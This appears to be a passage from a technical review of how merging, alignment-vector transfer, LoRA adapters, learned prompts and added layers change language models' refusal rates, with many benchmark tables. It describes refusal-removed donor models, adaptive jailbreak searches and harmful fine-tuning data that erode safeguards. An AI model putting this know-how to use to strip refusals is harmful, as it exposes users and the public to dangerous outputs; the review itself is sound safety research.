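All these donors descend from the recipient, yet the merged models range from 10 to 62%, in the same order as their donors. A fifth donor, produced by a failed attempt to remove refusals, still answered only 21% of the requests, and merging it did no damage. Descent from the recipient clearly doesn't make a donor safe to merge, and how the donor has changed since then matters more.

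Adapters trained on harmless data can also weaken refusals slightly, even when nobody intends it. A coding adapter left Qwen's rate at 24%, which the researchers regard as unchanged, but an adapter trained on Alpaca, a broad set of everyday instructions, raised it to 28%.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested sibling donors on HarmBench in *LED-Merging*. The recipient, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a harmful-compliance rate of 21.5%. The maths donor, the version of MAmmoTH2 trained on more data, had a rate of 42%, and the coding donor had a rate of 61.25%. Yue and colleagues made the maths donor from the pretrained Llama 3, so it is a true sibling of the recipient. Merging by task arithmetic gave a rate of 26.5% with the maths donor and 38% with the coding donor. Both rates lie between those of the parents, and the less safe donor again raised the rate more.

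The choice of method mattered much more here than in SkillSafe-Bench. For the coding donor, the standard methods gave rates from 17.25% to 45%. TIES was worse than task arithmetic in every Llama merge, probably because it can discard part of the safety update, as it did in the earlier four-weight example. The agreement to within 3.5 points therefore shouldn't reassure anyone merging siblings.

A merged model can answer more harmful requests than either parent, so the donor's own safety doesn't fully explain the effect of merging. *LED-Merging* also merged a Mistral chat model that answered 54.75% of HarmBench's requests with a maths specialist that answered 46%. The models produced by three standard methods answered 55.75%, 62% and 63.75%. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the parents answered 53% and 70%, and the TIES merge answered 80%.

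A plausible reason is how the parents are related. If each parent refuses partly because of changes that the other doesn't have, a merge that shrinks both sets of changes can produce a model that refuses less than either parent. In SkillSafe-Bench's main grid, where every donor descends from the recipient, no merge is noticeably less safe than its less safe parent. But the clear cases of a merge that is worse than all its parents also involve Mistral models, so something specific to that family could be the cause.

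In Hammoud's study, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 91.5 for alignment, not far behind Llama's 97.9. The Mistral chat models in the other two studies, though, answered about half of the harder requests in HarmBench. The versions may differ, but Hammoud's Mistral recipient could well have been less robust than its score suggests, which would help explain why it lost so much more than Llama did.

The size of the updates may also matter. MAmmoTH2 came from full fine-tuning on ten million examples, while the SkillSafe-Bench maths donor was trained with only a small adapter and a single pass through its data. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a case where a large refusal update dominated the merge. They fine-tuned one copy of a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, to refuse disguised harmful requests, using about 262,000 examples, and another to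 grade how harmful medical prompts are, using about 9,000.

The version of Gemma trained to refuse turned down 88% of harmful prompts. When it was merged in equal parts with a version trained to grade harm, using four different methods, the combined models still refused 81 to 85%, but accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%. In each layer, the weight update from refusal training was four to five times as large as the one from grading training. The caution that survived was rather crude, since the merged models also refused 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

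Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusing version on only 9,000 examples. Alone, it refused 77% of harmful prompts. Its merges refused 59% with linear averaging or SLERP, 69% with TIES and only 29% with DARE-TIES. This supports the idea that the larger update tends to dominate the merge, although the retrained version also refused less often before merging. Update size can't fully explain the effect, because one refusal-removed donor in SkillSafe-Bench had changed the weights only about an eighth as much as another and did just as much damage.

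On balance, the donor's own harmful-compliance rate is the best single predictor of how a merge will affect refusals. The model the donor was trained from affects that rate, and probably also makes some merges worse than the rate alone would predict. To test this directly, researchers could train two donors on the same mathematics data, one starting from the pretrained model and one from the recipient, then choose versions with equal harmful-compliance rates and merge each into the recipient. Morrison and colleagues made a similar comparison for general skills, but apparently nobody has done it for refusals.

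### Fixed-prompt and adaptive results

All the rates above come from fixed-prompt tests. Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive tests on some of their merges, in which an automated search with a fixed computing budget adjusted each prompt to the model under test. These tests used 50 requests chosen at random from the 400. This table compares the two kinds of test on those 50 requests, with λ = 0.6 for the merges.

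| | Fixed-prompt rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before merging | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B + maths | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B + refusal removed | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before merging | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B + maths | 6% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B + refusal removed | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 before merging | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 + maths | 64% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 + refusal removed | 58% | 68% |

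Qwen and Llama look about equally safe under fixed prompts, but the search got harmful answers from Qwen more than twice as often. With only 50 requests, these figures are rough, and the true rate for Qwen's maths merge under the search could plausibly be between 17 and 42%. The gap between that merge's fixed-prompt and search results is better established, because the search turned eight safe answers into harmful ones and no harmful answers into safe ones. A search with five times as many steps raised the rate for Qwen's maths merge to 40% and left the rate for Llama's at 12%.

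The gap was about 20 points for Qwen, 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral. Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to make a general gap their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points and met a statistical condition. The gap fell short of this, so they reported instead that fixed-prompt results fail to predict adaptive ones, and they acknowledged the change of plan.

They also tried a second test, which uses the same small set of rewordings for every model. It isn't adaptive in the strict sense, but it was often harsher than the search, and they used it to compare more recipients. Here the fixed-prompt rates come from all 400 requests and the reworded ones from the 50:

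| Recipient | Before merging: fixed prompts | Before merging: reworded | After maths merge: fixed prompts | After maths merge: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |

Gemma had the safest result on the fixed prompts but still answered about 60% of the reworded requests. Phi-4-mini looked less safe than Gemma on the fixed prompts, but its result hardly changed when the requests were reworded. The maths merges of Llama-3.1-8B were in between, answering 22 to 24% of the reworded requests.

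Much of this weakness existed before the merge. Gemma answered 64% of the reworded requests before merging and the smaller Qwen answered 76%, so the maths donor can't have caused their high rates. Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception, since its rate rose from 54% to 70% after merging. But that is only eight more answers out of 50, and the same merge lowered the rate from 20% to 10% under the automated search, so the rise is weak evidence that merging made the model less safe.

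Merging in a donor without refusals can greatly increase compliance with fixed prompts while helping a determined attacker less. On the full set of 400 requests, such a merge raised the smaller Qwen's fixed-prompt compliance rate from 20% to 46%, but its rate under adaptive search rose only from 48% to 54%. After the merge, simply asking got harmful answers to nearly as many requests as adaptive search had before it.

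Hammoud and colleagues tested only with fixed prompts. Their safety-aware merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM brought the alignment score back to 96.0, but the merged model might still fail an adaptive test, and so might the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Measuring what the merge itself contributed would require running the same adaptive test on both models.

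## Adding an existing alignment update to a model that has learned more

Developers can also take the change that safety training made to an older model and add it to a version of that model that has since learned more, rather than adding a skill to a model that already refuses harmful requests. Subtracting the older pretrained model P from its chat version P + S gives S, the alignment update. If further training has turned P into P + K, adding S gives P + K + S.

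Mathematically, this is the same as adding a skill vector to the recipient at full strength, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But the older model learned S before it had the knowledge in K, so if the composite refuses well, that is some evidence that old alignment can work with new capability. S also includes whatever else the chat training taught, such as how to follow instructions.

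The usual alternative is to keep training the finished chat model on new material. That model already has S, but the new training can overwrite S.

### Chat Vector and the order of training

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders directly. They wanted a version of Llama 2 that could chat in Traditional Chinese without repeating Meta's reinforcement learning from human feedback in a new language. They trained the pretrained Llama 2 13B on another 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, such as news, Wikipedia and government reports. Then they subtracted Llama 2's weights from Llama 2-Chat's and added the difference, which they call the chat vector, to the Chinese model.

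To measure toxicity, they gave each model about 2,200 openings of texts, translated into Chinese, and had an automatic scorer rate the continuations. The share of toxic continuations was 0.08 after the Chinese training and 0.01 once they added the chat vector. When they gave Llama 2-Chat itself the Chinese training, the share was 0.04. (The paper labels these figures as percentages, but 0.01% of 2,200 would be less than one continuation, so they are presumably fractions: 8%, 1% and 4%.)

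The two orders produce different models because training doesn't simply add a fixed K. K depends on the model that training starts from. Training that starts from the chat model changes whatever helps to predict Chinese text, including weights that the refusals depend on, and training on that text doesn't reward refusing. Training that starts from the pretrained model can't damage S, because S hasn't been added yet. Further training weakened the chat model's alignment but didn't remove it, since 4% is still half of 8%.

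A separate test used 200 Chinese safety prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. These are the percentages of unsafe answers, with an unweighted average in the last row. "Instructions" means fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses, mostly written by GPT-4.

| Category | Llama 2 → Chinese text → instructions | Llama 2 → Chinese text + chat vector | Llama 2 → Chinese text → instructions + chat vector | Llama 2-Chat → Chinese text → instructions |
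|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| Discrimination | 24.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Crime | 37.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 21.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

The last two columns are the fair comparison because both models had the same training in a different order. Adding the alignment last gave 47 unsafe answers out of 1,400, against 110 when it came first. It also made the model more helpful, with GPT-4 giving it an average rating of 7.37 out of 10, against 6.46. So the old alignment update, which came from a mostly English model, worked well in a language the model receiving it had only just learned properly.

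A side effect of the chat vector was that some composites replied in English. Without the instruction fine-tuning, only 62.6% of the composite's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and in a second family of models, Chinese-LLaMA, the figure was 20.9%. But English replies can't explain the result of the safest model in the table, which answered every safety prompt in Chinese.

Huang and colleagues also tried halving the chat vector to keep Chinese-LLaMA from switching languages. This worked, but the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 16.2%. The earlier three-skill merge had made a chat model much safer with only about a quarter of a safety vector. Chinese-LLaMA probably needed more because it was still a raw pretrained model and had to learn from the vector how to be an assistant at all. When the researchers added half the vector to a version that already followed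 instructions, unsafe answers averaged only 0.4%.

The evidence that the composite kept its new knowledge is weaker. On TMMLU+, a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese, a 7B version scored 25.9% before Huang and colleagues added the chat vector and 26.9% afterwards. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had hardly any knowledge to lose. The language results are more informative. GPT-4 rated the 7B composite's answers 6.58 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, while a version with ordinary Chinese fine-tuning scored 6.33 in Chinese and only 1.64 in English.

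More recent models have the same weakness when they gain knowledge after alignment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several finished chat models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. Their rates of compliance with direct harmful requests from a jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Some of these models had been trained on material about good values from the start of pretraining, but this did not clearly protect their refusals. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rates back to about 2%, so the order of training matters much less for a developer who still has the safety data.

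### Medicine and finance specialists

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) tested the idea on models with specialist expertise, whereas training on Chinese text mainly adds a language. The method is called MergeAlign. The researchers took two public models descended from the pretrained Llama-3-8B, one for medicine and one for finance. For each specialist, they computed its domain vector and the alignment vector of Llama-3-8B-Instruct relative to the pretrained model, then added both to that model at full strength.

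The table gives the average score on five tests in each field, and the percentage of safe answers to two sets of fixed prompts: 659 from an Anthropic red-teaming collection and 3,021 from BeaverTails.

| | Medicine: skill | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails | Finance: skill | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
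| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| Specialist with preference training (ORPO) | 59.8 | 45.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 49.6 | 83.7 |

MergeAlign made both specialists about as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and barely changed their average skill. ORPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, helped far less, but the researchers trained only a small adapter on 7,000 examples. Training all the weights of the medical model raised its BeaverTails score to 89.6 but slightly reduced its medical skill.

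These composites kept more of the recipient's safety than Hammoud and colleagues' merges of the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another biomedical model, probably because Hammoud's team subtracted the recipient from the donor, which removes part of S, while MergeAlign leaves S whole. SLERP, which also shrinks both updates, was less safe here too. The donors and safety tests differed between the two studies, so the comparison is not clean, but the MergeAlign researchers also found that coefficients below 1 gave worse results.

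The average scores stayed stable after the merge, but the finance specialist lost some skills and improved at others. Its score on ConvFinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, fell from 74.4 to 67.6. Its score for judging the sentiment of financial phrases rose from 65.6 to 74.3, higher than either parent model's.

A more serious gap is that the safety prompts are general, so they don't test whether the medical composite refuses harmful requests that it can answer well only because of its new medical knowledge. This case matters most when an old alignment update is added to a model with new capabilities. The researchers list safety tests for each field as future work, and they didn't report over-refusal. In one of their examples, the composite is asked about making a walkway slippery and advises against it, which is sensible if the user is planning a prank but unhelpful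 if they are building an ice slide.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a harder case because the new skill changes how the model arrives at everything it says. The skill can still be added by arithmetic on the weights. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) used two Qwen2.5 models with the same initial weights and training data, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. It subtracted the fine-tuned model's weights from the other's and added the difference to a compatible instruction-following model. At 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 4.9% on GSM8K and 12.3% on BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

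Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, looked at safety as well. For reasoning they used public models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. For safety they fine-tuned the ordinary instruction-following versions of Qwen and Llama on a safety dataset. They found that standard merges often lost much of the reasoning and much of the safety together, and they designed a method to avoid this:

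1. Compute the reasoning vector and the safety vector, both relative to the pretrained model.
2. Run 100 maths examples through the reasoning model and 100 preference examples through the safety model. For each weight, measure the gradient, which is roughly how much the model's error would change if someone nudged that weight.
3. Keep the reasoning changes at the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients, and the safety changes at the 5% with the largest.
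4. Drop any weight that is on both lists, then add the remaining changes to the pretrained model at full strength.

Most merging methods look for the weights that matter most, but Yang and colleagues choose the weights with the smallest gradients for reasoning. They justify this with an experiment on Qwen 7B. Adding only the reasoning changes at the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients gave a GSM8K score of 83.2, while adding the changes at the weights with the largest gradients broke the model. However, changes to weights with small gradients are also the least likely to do damage, so part of that score may be ability the pretrained model already had.

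In this table, "skill" is the average of nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, and "harm" is the harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench.

| | Qwen 7B: skill | Harm | Qwen 14B: skill | Harm | Qwen 32B: skill | Harm | Llama 8B: skill | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 50.9 | 8% | 65.1 | 6% | 68.3 | 4% | 31.4 | 2% |
| Reasoning model | 64.9 | 46% | 78.4 | 21% | 82.5 | 26% | 62.0 | 30% |
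| Linear averaging | 37.8 | 31% | 61.1 | 10% | 65.9 | 6% | 39.8 | 4% |
| Task arithmetic | 44.6 | 40% | 68.1 | 9% | 67.8 | 11% | 41.0 | 16% |
| TIES | 13.5 | 2% | 62.6 | 56% | 69.2 | 46% | 38.4 | 20% |
| ReasonAny | 59.3 | 8% | 75.4 | 3% | 78.5 | 4% | 57.0 | 2% |

ReasonAny's harm rate was equal to or lower than the safety model's in all four families, and it kept over 90% of the reasoning model's average skill. It lost more on the hardest problems. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, scores fell from 60% to 33% for Qwen 7B and from 73% to 57% for Qwen 32B.

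On Qwen 7B, the TIES composite scored 0.8% on GSM8K and mostly produced nonsense. It still looks very safe on HarmBench because the benchmark's classifier checks for harmful content, and gibberish contains none. A low harmful-compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the composite can still answer ordinary questions.

On the two larger Qwen models, the TIES merges answered 56% and 46% of the harmful requests, far more than either parent. Earlier clear cases of this had all involved Mistral models, so these results weaken the idea that something peculiar to Mistral caused it.

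The comparison is unfair to plain merging in one important respect. Yang and colleagues ran task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, which added only 30% of each update, while ReasonAny used a coefficient of 1. They didn't test full-strength addition, which produced MergeAlign's good results and might be worth trying. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the updates that produced DeepSeek's Llama 8B reasoning model and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct point in almost unrelated directions.

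The ReasonAny figures also warrant some caution. Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE each get the same scores on GSM8K, MATH and two science tests whether the second parent is a safety model or a biomedical one. Different merges are unlikely to agree to two decimal places on so many tests, so some of these scores probably come from other models. The paper also gives two harmfulness scores, 1.19 and 0.84, for what seems to be the same ReasonAny composite. The large gaps in the table may well be real, but independent replication would help confirm them.

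### How far the newer model can drift

An old update fits a newer model only if their lists of weights match. Cao and colleagues require the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokenizer, which splits text into word-pieces. Small mismatches can be handled. When Huang and colleagues added a chat vector from Mistral to Breeze, a Chinese model with a larger vocabulary, they left out the layers that depend on the vocabulary and halved the vector's remaining values. The result still scored higher than Breeze's own chat version. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a way to transfer fine-tuning between releases and suggests removing or copying layers when the two models differ in depth.

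Developers also need the pretrained model, because without it they can't isolate S. *IKnow* (2025) points out that companies often withhold it, since a model without post-training may pose safety risks.

Old updates transfer well between close releases. Cao's team added the update from Llama 3 Instruct to the pretrained Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the combined model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance on twelve benchmarks. But it also kept the old update's limits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 49.8, close to Llama 3 Instruct's 50.0 and well below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 66.2. An old safety update might likewise carry over the older model's refusals, including their gaps, but none of the twelve benchmarks measures refusals.

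Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, measured what happens as the gap grows. They took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 maths examples. Then they added the update from each snapshot to the others. The first three snapshots come from general pretraining on web text, and the last two from a shorter stage with better data and more science and maths. These are the GSM8K scores for the three latest snapshots:

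| Source of the update | Added to snapshot 3 | Added to snapshot 4 | Added to snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Snapshot 1 (300,000 steps) | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Snapshot 2 (600,000 steps) | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Snapshot 3 (929,000 steps) | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Snapshot 4 (6,000 steps into the second stage) | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Snapshot 5 (12,000 steps into the second stage) | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
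| Fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The update from snapshot 4 worked slightly better on snapshot 5 than direct fine-tuning did, but the updates from snapshots 1 and 2 cut snapshot 5's score from 65.5 to below 20. In this experiment, then, transfer worked between nearby snapshots and failed abruptly between more distant ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to whether the two models lie in a connected low-error region of weight space. The receiving model's ability also matters, since snapshots 1 to 3 gained much less from any borrowed update than from direct fine-tuning. Further training can repair a bad transfer. Fine-tuning snapshot 5 after adding the update from snapshot 1 brought its score to 78.6.

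The successful safety transfers probably involved little drift. Huang's 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese are a tiny addition to the roughly two trillion tokens in Llama 2's original pretraining. No one seems to have published a version of the OLMo experiment that uses a safety update and measures refusals. It would be easy to run and would show whether refusals stop transferring before or after the composite's skills break down.

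Applying MergeAlign to Qwen2.5-Math-7B reduced both its safety and its mathematical ability, although the same method made a Qwen coding model safer with little effect on its coding. The MergeAlign researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, but drift could also explain the result, and it would fit the ReasonAny results too. DeepSeek built its 7B Qwen reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but built the 14B and 32B ones from the general Qwen2.5 models. Yang's team measured all the reasoning vectors from the general models, so only the 7B vector also contains the maths model's extra pretraining. The TIES and DARE merges produced nonsense only at 7B. A developer would notice the lost ability in both failures. A composite that kept its new skill but lost its refusals would be more dangerous, because the developer might not notice.

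## Adapters, extra layers and attached models

Merging needs two models whose lists of weights match. Developers can avoid that requirement by leaving the recipient's weights alone and adding new parameters that supply the skill, such as an adapter, extra layers or a whole second model. Refusals may still change even though the original weights don't, because refusing also depends on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a request. An added part has to change some of those activations to do anything useful.

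### How a LoRA adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce a new list. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the layer computes

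output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the composite begins as an exact copy of the recipient.

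An adapter with few parameters can still have a large effect. It can change the layer's output in only 16 directions, but the formula doesn't limit the size of the change, and every later layer receives the altered output. Removing the adapter restores the recipient, including its refusals. While the adapter is attached, the model behaves exactly like one with the weights W + BA, so the maths adapters in SkillSafe-Bench could be merged like any other task vector.

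Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning that left its original weights frozen. They identified a small set of activation directions associated with refusing. In a run that seems to have used only ten harmful examples, the model's response to harmful requests along those directions progressively weakened, to 68% of its original strength after 1,000 steps, while the harmful-compliance rate rose from 7% to 41%. Refusals can evidently fail even when all the original weights are unchanged, though this result doesn't prove that the weaker response caused the failures.

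### What capability adapters do to refusals

The best evidence on ordinary capability adapters comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They trained LoRA adapters for several skills on four small chat models and, for each skill, chose the most accurate version, as a developer probably would. They then gave each chosen version 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. "Harm" below is the percentage of answers labelled unsafe.

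| Recipient | Harm before | School maths: accuracy | Harm after | Science: accuracy | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 9.7 → 35.8 | 11.2 | 26.1 → 55.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 45.9 → 68.5 | 6.9 | 48.1 → 74.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 57.7 → 72.8 | 8.5 | 29.5 → 75.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 44.4 → 76.8 | 7.0 | 23.7 → 77.7 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 54 points, while harm changed by less than two points in three of the four models and fell sharply in the fourth, Qwen3-4B. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the models learning the expected answer format, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format could make them underestimate a model's performance. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that a large gain on a test must make a model lose its refusals.

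Safety test results depended on when in training the model was tested. Harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and fell later, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand. A developer who stopped early to save money could therefore get a less safe model than one who trained for longer.

The choice of test prompts can also reverse the conclusion. After the maths training, Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. The table averages over such differences and uses only fixed prompts.

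Two other adapters taught the models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter and reading questions with yes or no. Some models then gave similar one-word answers to the safety prompts. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the multiple-choice adapter appeared to raise Qwen3-8B's harm rate from 6.8% to 35.8%. The problem was more extreme in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), where some experimental adapters made a Llama model repeat itself endlessly. A smaller version of Llama Guard labelled 99.4% of the output unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in any of 300 replies. Incoherent output also made the broken TIES merge of Qwen 7B look safe, so an automatic safety score can mislead in either direction when the combined model no longer writes sensible answers.

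#### A conflicting result

Asif and Amiri also trained an adapter on school maths problems for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model reached 81% accuracy but complied with 34 to 39% of the harmful requests in three standard collections, compared with the 6.9% that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for the same model and maths dataset. Adapters for medical questions and general instructions gave similar rates, between 33% and 39.5%. After the maths training, Gemma-2-2B complied with even more of the harmful requests, at 39 to 46%.

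The two teams used different safety prompts and training settings, and either difference could have contributed to the gap in their results. The prompts probably can't explain the whole gap, because the original Llama refuses nearly all requests of the kind that Asif and Amiri used. Their rates for harmless training are rounded to whole or half percentages, so they may be less exact than they look. For now, the larger study, which has matched before-and-after scores, seems the better guide to what usually happens, but the smaller one is a reason not to assume it will always happen.

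Other researchers have also found that the effect of harmless training varies. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found the damage inconsistent across datasets and training settings. They wanted a reliable failure to test a repair method on, so they added unsafe examples to the training data.

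#### Harmful examples in the training data

Their mixture contained 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. The following percentages are for adapters without the team's repair.

| Recipient | Following instructions | Harmful-compliance rate | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.6 → 83.0 | 2.7 → 60.6 | 72.0 → 73.4 |
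| Gemma-3-4B-it | 76.5 → 84.4 | 2.5 → 48.9 | 77.1 → 76.1 |

Both models got better at the skill and kept their general knowledge, but lost about half of their refusals or more. Someone who tested only what the first and last columns measure would think the adapter was a success. The compliance figures are somewhat rough, because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as compliance. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also reports that compliance reached 94 to 96% when 5% of the training examples were harmful. This makes the training data a bigger concern than the adapter method, and developers who download a finished adapter often can't inspect that data.

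Paul's main experiment also suggests that the effect on harmful compliance depends on what the adapter learned. Paul compared Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct adapters trained on good answers with others trained to prefer worse ones. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers had an average harmful-compliance rate of 26.6%, and the rate generally rose with longer training. Those trained to prefer unhelpful answers averaged 15.3%, not far above the 11.2% for adapters trained on good answers. The two kinds of bad training differed only in their data. Because Paul didn't compare the adapters with the unmodified model, the experiment can't show whether the good adapters weakened refusals too.

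#### Learned prompts

Refusals can also weaken when the added part leaves every layer unchanged. In Prompt-Tuning, the developer trains a few lists of numbers and places them in front of the user's text, where they work like extra words but don't correspond to any real word. P-Tuning is a more elaborate version.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared these two methods with LoRA and with IA³, which learns multipliers that scale some of a model's activations. They trained versions of four chat models on harmless conversations and tested each version with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. They excluded models that had failed or could no longer hold a decent conversation, leaving 235. Safety fell by 2.6 points on average, too little to distinguish from no change.

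That average combines methods with different effects. P-Tuning lowered average safety in all 11 categories and Prompt-Tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each raised it in six. Taraghi and colleagues suspect that learned prompts do more damage because they alter the model's input directly and may bypass its safeguards. Safety training taught the model to refuse requests written in ordinary words, so it's plausible that it refuses less reliably after a learned prefix that no user could type.

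A high starting score didn't prevent a decline in safety either. Gemma answered 92% of the requests safely before training, second only to Llama's 94%, but it was the only one of the four models with a statistically significant average decline.

The team then trained 96 more versions on coding examples. Overall safety fell, again most with learned prompts, and didn't differ significantly from that of comparable models trained on conversations. The team didn't measure how much better these models became at coding, so it couldn't relate their loss of safety to the skill gained.

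People also use several adapters at once. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters can be unsafe when combined, even if each one passes safety tests alone. Developers therefore need to test the exact combination they plan to release.

### Extra layers

Developers can also make a model deeper to give it more room for new knowledge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called depth up-scaling in *SOLAR 10.7B*. It copies a model with n layers, removes the last m layers from the original and the first m from the copy, and stacks what remains of the copy on top of what remains of the original. The result has 2(n − m) layers.

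*XMainframe* (2024), for example, used the method to build a model for working with old mainframe software. It took two copies of a 30-layer coding model, removed the last six layers from the first and the first six from the second, and stacked the second on top of the first to make a 48-layer model. Layers 7 to 24 of the original therefore appear twice, and the number of parameters grows from about 7 billion to 10.5 billion.

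The join between the two halves is a weak point because the copy of layer 7 now receives the output of layer 24, although it was trained on the output of layer 6. XMainframe notes that stacked models initially perform worse than the originals, so developers train them further. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025), which compares several ways of adding layers, trains every layer when it uses SOLAR's method.

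The join in a stacked model could therefore disrupt its refusals immediately, and later training could overwrite them, as training on Chinese text partly did to Llama 2-Chat's. The SOLAR results don't show whether this happens. Kim and colleagues report the model's performance on language tasks, and they trained its chat version to follow instructions after the stacking, so there were no refusals from an earlier chat model to preserve.

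Block expansion, the method behind LLaMA Pro, is gentler. As *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* describes it, the developer divides the recipient's layers into groups, adds new layers on top of each group, and trains only the new ones. Each new layer is a copy of an existing layer, with some weights set to zero so that its result is zero. In this kind of model, each layer adds its result to its input, so the new layers initially pass everything through unchanged. At the start of training, the expanded model therefore gives exactly the same answers as the recipient.

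As the new layers learn, they begin to change what the original layers above them receive. They also have far more trainable parameters than a typical LoRA adapter. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* added 16 layers to the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, which added roughly 3.5 billion parameters and brought the total to 11.5 billion. That is enough to relearn a great deal, including how to answer requests that the original layers would have refused.

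Neither method seems to have a published before-and-after test of refusals. A useful experiment would be to expand a chat model, train the new layers on harmless maths problems, and compare its refusals with those of a LoRA version trained on the same problems. If both versions reached the same maths score, this would show whether the extra capacity matters for safety.

### Attaching a second model

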